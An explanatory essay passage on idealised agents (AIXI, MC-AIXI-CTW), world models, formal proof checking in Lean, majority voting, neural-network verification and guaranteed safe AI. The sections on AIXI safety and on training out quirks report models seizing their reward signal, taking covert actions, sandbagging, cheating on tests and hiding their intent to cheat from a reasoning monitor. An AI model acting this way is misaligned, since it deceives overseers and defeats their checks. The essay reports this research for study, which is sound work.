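best action = arg max(a₁) Σ(o₁r₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [r₁ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards. Each maximum is over the actions available at that step, and each sum after it is over the observations and rewards that could follow. The last sum is over all programs q that produce the whole sequence, past and imagined future.

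Suppose only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, while the longer one predicts 0 for left and 5 for right. The expected rewards are 0.89 for left and 0.56 for right, so AIXI goes left. If the longer program predicted 10 for right instead, the expected reward for right would rise to 1.11, and AIXI would go right even though it gives that program a probability of only 1/9.

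No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is. AIXI considers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next observation. A program that has run for a year might produce it tomorrow or never, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle such questions for every program. A computer could get closer to the right weights by running more programs for longer, but it couldn't tell in general how close it was.

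AIXI has flaws even as an ideal. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter note in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that it sometimes explores too little to find the best long-term behaviour, and that it can do badly forever if it starts with a bad prior (the initial weights it gives to programs). These weights depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. If "every new action leads to disaster" is a very short program in the chosen language, AIXI may never try anything new.

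### The two replacements in MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues call their practical version MC-AIXI-CTW, after the two methods that replace AIXI's planning and learning. Their hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent can't see the whole maze. The agent has four actions, and each observation and reward together take up 24 bits, so AIXI would weigh as many as 2 × 10^31 different futures over just four steps.

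MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo tree search instead. It simulates a possible future by choosing actions and drawing the observations and rewards at random from its model, then adds up the rewards. Later simulations favor actions that have done well so far but also try those with few attempts. In Pac-Man, the agent ran 500 simulations per move while learning. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates of each action's value converge to those that an exhaustive search of the same model would give.

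For learning, context tree weighting (CTW) replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models that predict each bit from the bits just before it. If the sequence 01 has appeared four times and was followed by 1 three of those times, a model that looks back two bits gives 1 a probability of (3 + ½)/(4 + 1), or 70 percent, the next time 01 appears. Each model is a tree that determines how far to look back in each situation. There are five such trees if they can look back up to two bits, and more than 200 billion if they can look back up to six.

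CTW calculates the exact weighted average of all these trees' predictions without evaluating each tree separately, and it gives simpler trees more weight. It is an approximation because it leaves out every program that isn't such a tree. In Pac-Man, the trees used about the last 96 bits, or roughly four moves.

The agent also needed a rule of thumb for exploring. AIXI tries unfamiliar actions when it expects the information to increase its reward within its planning horizon, but few discoveries do so within the agent's horizon of four moves. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random, almost always at first and still 37 percent of the time after 100,000 moves.

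With enough experience and search, MC-AIXI-CTW came close to the best possible play in eight small tasks. These included mazes, noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and a form of poker with three cards. The search took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds per action. Poker needed only 0.1 seconds of search per action, but it required 5 million rounds of action and feedback.

Pac-Man has about 10^60 possible states, and the agent started without knowing the rules or the maze. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. This may be because it remembered only the last four moves and planned only four ahead, which would give it little reason to prefer one direction.

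Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect this version to handle real images or sound, because the trees would need too much experience to predict them. Aslanides and colleagues had a similar problem in a far simpler setting. A six-by-six grid in which each square is either empty or a wall has 2^36 possible layouts, or about 70 billion, too many to keep in memory. In one version of their experiment, they told the agent the layout but not where the reward was, which left only 36 possibilities. In the other, the agent kept a separate estimate for each square. In both versions, the designers used their knowledge of the problem to decide what the agent could leave out.

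### An agent inside its world

AIXI is separate from the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game who can keep every possible game in mind. A real agent is a small part of its world. A delivery robot can't store the position of every object in a city, and a complete model would also have to include the robot's own memory.

The world might still follow simple rules. The rules of chess fit on a page, although no computer could list all the positions. An agent might likewise store the exact laws of physics, but it couldn't store where everything is or calculate future events quickly enough to act on them.

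This weakens the mathematical guarantees for agents like AIXI, because many of them assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Veness and colleagues give a bound for an agent that averages the predictions of several models. If we square the differences between its predicted probabilities and the true ones, and add them up over all its steps, the expected total is at most

−ln w + D

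for any model on the list. Here w is the model's initial weight and D is its KL divergence from the true environment over those steps. If a 1,000-bit program describes the environment exactly, D is zero and AIXI's total error is at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, however long it runs. If every model is slightly wrong, D can keep growing. At 0.01 per step, it reaches 10,000 after a million steps, so the formula no longer guarantees that the agent will ever stop making errors.

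An embedded agent also has to reason about itself, which makes it harder to compare actions. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the $5, it assigns a probability of zero to taking the $10. The usual formula for the expected value of taking the $10 would then divide zero by zero. A partial remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, much as Veness and colleagues made theirs explore. It can then learn what each action does if it faces similar choices often enough.

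### Why a capable agent needs some model

If a complete model is impossible, an agent may be able to act without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look again instead of relying on a stored description. A computer-using agent does something similar when it takes a new screenshot after each click.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at many multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions, even if its designers never gave it a separate model. Looking at the environment again isn't enough. The term "world model" has many meanings (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), but in the theorem it means a set of estimated probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to another given state.

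The proof shows how to recover these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot often pushes a sticky door, and we want to know how likely it is to open. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then have the door open at most 30 times in the next 100 pushes
- press a blue button, then have it open more than 30 times

A competent robot presses the button that gives it the better chance, so its choice shows whether more than 30 openings are likely. We can repeat the test with other numbers. If the robot switches from blue to red at around 30, we can infer that the door opens on about 30 percent of pushes without looking inside the robot's network.

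Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.075 for an event with a probability of 0.5. For one with a probability of 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet this standard of competence and still behave as if a one-in-a-hundred event never happened.

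The theorem is therefore consistent with the argument in *Embedded Agency*. A capable agent needs a model, but the model can be incomplete. Richens and colleagues expect less capable agents to learn mainly the common transitions, which is another reason to expect errors in rare cases.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. This last condition excludes environments where mistakes can be irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. An agent that only has to achieve goals with its next action doesn't need a model. The proof shows that someone could recover a model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

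Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The theorem's guarantee didn't apply to their agents, because they failed completely at some goals. But the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result also holds for agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one-half. At one-half, a robot could toss a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons every time and still have at least half the best possible chance of success, but nobody could learn anything about the door from its choices. For agents that don't choose at random, the paper also proves a tighter limit that shrinks roughly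 as (log n)/n and requires competence at far fewer goals.

Cifuentes's extension to environments the agent only partly observes tells us less about real agents than it may seem to. The goals refer to the true state of the world and have no time limit, so an agent can eventually achieve them by moving at random, without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if there were a penalty for taking too long. If the goals instead refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world. For example, an agent that only has to reach a page saying "booking confirmed" may not need to know whether the airline has reserved a seat.

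### Memory and the harness

An agent can make up for an incomplete view of the world by remembering what it has already seen. AIXI uses its entire history, while MC-AIXI-CTW used about the last four moves in Pac-Man. Agents built on language models remember much more, but their context window limits how much text the model can process at once.

The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, controls what goes into the model's context window. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and each action adds 2,000, including the description of the resulting screen, it fills up after 100 actions. Many harnesses then replace the text of the earlier steps with a summary written by the model. Some also save notes to files that the agent can search later, though this only helps if the agent searches when it needs to and uses the right search terms.

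A summary does no harm if it leads the agent to the same actions as the full history would. But nobody can check this in advance, because a detail that seems irrelevant now may matter later. If the user said at the start not to book with a certain airline and the summary leaves this out, the agent may book with that airline 200 actions later. The risk grows each time the model summarises an earlier summary.

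### Is it useful to start from an ideal?

Researchers disagree about whether it helps to think of practical agents as approximations to an ideal such as AIXI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *MIRI's Approach* that researchers should first learn how to solve a problem with unlimited computation, and uses chess as its main example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a supposed chess-playing machine was a hoax, but partly because he mistakenly thought no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfectly by searching through all the possible moves. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in a 1997 match, couldn't search the whole game, but its designers knew that their shortcuts replaced that full search.

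MIRI applies the same test to AI. If programmers couldn't write a program for some goal even with a computer the size of Jupiter, they probably aren't ready to design a practical approximation. AIXI passes the test for maximising a reward signal, but MIRI argues that nobody knows how to write a program that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict observations and rewards, and nothing in the method identifies which part of a program represents a carbon atom. A faster computer wouldn't help, because researchers don't yet know what the program should compute.

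Studying an ideal agent can also reveal dangers before anyone builds a real one. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* describes how Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that some agents like AIXI would take control of their own reward signal instead of doing the task. The next year, Bill Hibbard showed that an agent could avoid this under certain conditions, including that its goal refers to its internal model of the world. This solution depends on how good the model is, so it would be less secure in an agent with an approximate model. According to the article, approximating AIXI may not be a fruitful route to human-level AI, but the safety results are still useful and also apply to versions of AIXI that a computer could run in principle.

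Critics reply that an ideal can't explain why one practical method works better than another. Mathematics has a simple example. Both of these sums approach π as we add more terms:

4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + 4/9 − …

3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + 4/(6×7×8) − 4/(8×9×10) + …

After five terms, the first sum gives 3.340 and the second 3.1397. The second is about 100 times more accurate, but we couldn't have predicted this from knowing that both approach π. Similarly, two agents might both match AIXI if they had unlimited computation, yet perform very differently on a real computer. The critics add that AIXI's advantage over every practical agent comes from calculations that no practical agent can do, so AIXI offers little guidance on which calculations to keep.

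Experiments by Veness and colleagues give some support to each side. They compared their tree search with a simpler planner that estimates the value of each immediate action by simulating random moves after it. Both used the same learned model and the same number of simulations, but only the tree search is guaranteed to approach the ideal plan as simulations increase. Approaching the ideal mattered on a task that required standing up before opening a door, where the tree search earned an average reward of 3.97 per step and the simpler planner averaged −0.97. It made little difference on the other seven tasks, where the two planners' average rewards differed by 0.05 or less.

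AIXI is most useful when designers start from it and keep track of what they replace. If MC-AIXI-CTW fails, they can check whether its trees predicted badly, its search missed a good plan or its horizon was too short. Today's language-model agents came from next-token prediction and reinforcement learning rather than from AIXI, so calling them approximations to it doesn't give designers a similar list of faults to check. Bounded optimality compares a program only with others that the same machine could run. This avoids the critics' objection to ideals that no machine can reach, but finding the best such program is usually too hard.

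## Can the quirks be removed or bounded?

Designers who can't find the best program for a machine can still reduce the errors of the one they have. The simplest way is to solve part of the problem with an exact method, which works best when people can state that part precisely.

### Exact tools

A language model that writes a hospital's nursing rota itself may put a nurse on two wards at once. It could instead translate the hospital's rules into formulas and pass them to a constraint solver, a program that either finds a rota satisfying every formula or proves that none exists.

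In 2022, Luyu Gao, Aman Madaan and colleagues measured the benefit of such tools with a method called PAL, in which a language model writes a short program for each school maths problem and a computer runs it. The model solved 72 percent of the problems this way, compared with about 66 percent when it reasoned in words. When the researchers replaced some of the numbers with very large ones, accuracy fell to little more than 20 percent when the model reasoned in words, but only to about 61 percent when it wrote programs. Since the computer did the arithmetic exactly, the remaining errors came from the programs the model wrote.

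The solver can likewise return a rota that breaks any rule missing from its model of the problem. Exact tools can also be slow, because scheduling problems are often NP-hard. The slowdown is sometimes small, though, as Anthropic found when it returned to exact top-k. No exact method exists for much of what people ask of language models, such as writing a tactful letter.

### How a computer checks a proof

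Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A model can search for a mathematical proof by guesswork, and its heuristics do no harm if an exact procedure then checks every step. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft, makes this possible:

1. Somebody writes the theorem in Lean, using precise definitions.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, often with commands that search for missing steps.
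3. Lean expands the proof into very basic steps.
4. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results.

For example, a number is even if it is double a whole number. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2k and 2m, is even, a model must therefore supply a whole number whose double is 2k + 2m, and show that it works. If the model supplies k + m, the kernel can confirm that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). If it supplies k × m, no valid step leads to the conclusion, and the kernel rejects the proof however convincing the accompanying explanation is.

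A file of Lean code doesn't by itself show that its author has proved the theorem. An author can mark a gap in the proof with the word "sorry" and fill it later, or add the desired theorem as a new axiom. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore lists checks for whether the proof uses only the standard axioms and whether Lean compiles the file that contains the main theorem.

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

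### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

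OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction in two others that depended on it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

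Estimates of how much of the collection had formal proofs also differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third of the results, while Infobae, citing OpenAI's repository, gives 42 percent of the main results. An OpenAI representative said the company had released about half of the results without full verification. These figures may measure different things, and OpenAI planned to add more Lean proofs after the release.

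The three withdrawals don't give an error rate, because checking the rest is slow. Bañuelos (2026) notes in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that the other 719 manuscripts were still public in late October, but nobody yet knew how many were right. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory. He considered only seven relevant, and just one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

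OpenAI had faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale in February, when it published attempts at ten research problems in *First Proof*, a test created by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to check without experts. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably right, but it rejected another it had been confident in after feedback from experts.

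Formal checking is becoming much faster. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of Lean. By November, the company said the same work took 30 hours. Translation can also reveal human errors. Quanta Magazine reports that the AI company Axiom Math says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups.

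### What a valid proof leaves open

If the axioms are sound and the checker works, a formal proof guarantees the exact statement written in Lean, but not the explanation published with it.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a model can correct a false proof while translating it into Lean. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean therefore confirmed the theorem but not the original argument, which was still wrong.

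They also found mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version is weaker because it requires five. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem can therefore be true even if parts of the written paper remain unchecked.

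The statement itself also needs checking, because a valid proof might prove something other than what was intended. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, he used a statement that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers isolated that statement and used two separate tools to confirm that the code proved it.

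Outside mathematics, there is seldom a vetted statement to prove. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of names but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmer must also require that the output contain the same names as the input. If a developer trained a model on the incomplete specification, reinforcement learning could favour the program that returns an empty list, since it is the easiest to prove correct.

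The gaps are harder to see in large applications. Metz's *Cyber Defence* describes companies that use AI and Lean to prove software free of bugs. People must first specify how the software should behave, and they can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once others start using it.

### Voting over repeated attempts

Where no exact check is available, a system can answer several times and take a majority vote. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time and its attempts fail independently. The majority of three attempts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

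0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

For three times the computation, accuracy rises from 90 to 97.2 percent and errors fall by almost three-quarters.

Now suppose the model always gets the same 10 percent of questions wrong and the rest right. Its accuracy is still 90 percent, but all three attempts agree on every question, so voting changes nothing. In a mixed case, the model might always fail on 6 percent of questions and make enough random errors on the others to bring its accuracy to 90 percent. Three attempts would then raise accuracy to about 93.5 percent, and no number of attempts could raise it above 94 percent. Voting can also lower accuracy on some questions. If the model gets a question right in only 40 percent of attempts, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time.

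Real models make both kinds of error. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that voting over 40 attempts raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model on school maths problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

Using different models doesn't make the errors independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

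Even exact checkers can accept the same false proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the bug behind the Collatz "disproof". But according to Lean's release notes (2026), Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. According to the notes on a later Lean bug, nanoda and the kernel had both accepted the same false proof.

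Cross-checking still makes an undetected error much less likely. For the Riemann hypothesis, the volunteers used several checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, provided the axioms of set theory are sound. Few other fields have checkers of this quality.

### Training out a quirk

Voting can't remove a consistent error, but such an error is easier to find. Developers can then train the model on examples of the right behaviour or stop rewarding the wrong behaviour. The corrected model needs no extra computation to run, but the correction may not extend to cases unlike the examples, as KataGo's defences failed to do.

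Some fixes carry over to new situations. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere trained two OpenAI models to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as hiding information from a user or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. However, the trained models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

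Other fixes work in only one setting. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotage. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting helped more. It still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

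Training can also hide a quirk. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. A monitor given the model's written reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one given only its actions. The researchers then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough training, the model still cheated often, but its written reasoning no longer revealed the intention, so the monitor missed most cases.

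The evidence from 2026 is similarly mixed. OpenAI removed the reward that caused the goblins, but too late for GPT-5.5. Cheating has been harder to eliminate, as METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed, because any new set of training tasks with flawed scoring can teach it again.

### Proving facts about a neural network

Testing after such training covers only the inputs that developers try. The goal of neural-network verification is to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some range. This is possible in principle for networks whose units output zero when their sum is negative and otherwise pass the sum through unchanged. Once we fix which units output zero, the network is a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly. But if k units could do either within the range, there may be 2^k cases to check.

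Verifiers reduce this number by calculating limits on each unit's sum. If a sum can't be negative anywhere in the range, the unit is always on and needs no split. The limits are approximate. They always contain the true values but can be much too wide. Suppose two units both output x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks each unit's range separately calculates limits of −1 and 1, because it doesn't account for the two outputs being equal. Such errors build up over many layers, and the verifier then has to split more cases or stop without an answer.

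Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification of this kind is NP-complete. They also applied it to 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 units, allowing up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of active and inactive units. Their verifier avoided checking most of these and proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. It also found an input on which a network broke one of the rules. Some of the proofs took hours. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has more than two million comparable units, each of which processes every token. Later verifiers can handle much larger networks than Katz's, but they mostly check how a network responds to very small changes to one input.

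A weaker guarantee is possible for networks of any size. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues added random noise to many copies of an image and had the classifier vote on them. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, slight alterations to the image provably can't change the result. The margin is estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method gave correct answers guaranteed against alterations of total size up to 0.5 for 49 percent of the images. Each guarantee took about 100,000 runs of the network.

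The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Changing all 150,528 numbers in a small image by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives a total size of about 1.5. A pattern too faint for people to see can therefore be three times the size the guarantee covers. The guarantee also covers only changes to a particular photograph. Nobody has a formula for "every picture of a panda", so no verifier can prove that a classifier recognises them all.

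### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want developers to prove limits on the harm that powerful AI systems can do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Stuart Russell, who helped define bounded optimality, is a co-author.

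For an AI controller in a chemical plant, the world model would describe how pressure in each tank responds to the valves. The specification might limit the chance of exceeding a safe pressure to one in a million per year. Developers wouldn't necessarily have to analyse the controller's neural network. The verifier could check each proposed action regardless of how the network found it, as Lean does with a proof, and switch to a simple, proven controller if the check failed.

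The main argument for this approach is that testing can't establish very low risks. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take some three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. An AI system might also behave differently when it detects a test, as Schoen and colleagues' results suggest. A proof covers every case in the model, including ones no tester thought of. To write one, people also have to state their assumptions, which others can challenge.

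Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model or specification. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply only to models of the world, and that nobody can model things like the human body in enough detail to prove that an action won't harm anyone. Writing the specification is at least as difficult, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to a person or a society.

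A small chance that a proof's model is wrong can add more risk than the proof allows for. Suppose a proof limits the risk of disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that its model omits something important. The overall risk could then be slightly more than 1 percent, and a stronger proof using the same model would hardly reduce it.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a complete model of the world is out of reach. A model can leave out details and still support a guarantee if it errs on the side of caution, for example by allowing for any pressure the tank might plausibly reach. But a cautious model can rule out useful actions along with dangerous ones. They also expect AI systems to help write models and proofs. Progress in Lean since 2024 makes the help with proofs more plausible, but someone would still have to work out which theorem about the world to prove.

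Many engineers think that complete models and proofs are unnecessary. Yann LeCun often compares AI to jet engines, which became extremely reliable through years of testing and refinement. On this view, developers should test their approximations, leave safety margins, monitor systems in use and fix what goes wrong. Waymo's driverless cars offer some support for this view. They depend heavily on neural networks that nobody has proved safe, yet Waymo researchers reported in 2025 that the cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver and had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road.

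Even that record was too short to establish the risk of death. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over the distance Waymo's cars had covered. Waymo also started in a few cities and expanded gradually, and its engineers could study each crash before the next, whereas developers of a language model may release it to millions of people in one day.

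The two approaches can be combined, as in aviation, where engineers analyse and prove what they can and monitor the rest. Testing and repair works well when people can survive the first serious accident and learn from it. Supporters of the two approaches disagree most about accidents that might not be survivable. Dalrymple and colleagues want a guarantee against these in advance, while their critics reply that a proof based on an inadequate model would provide only false confidence.
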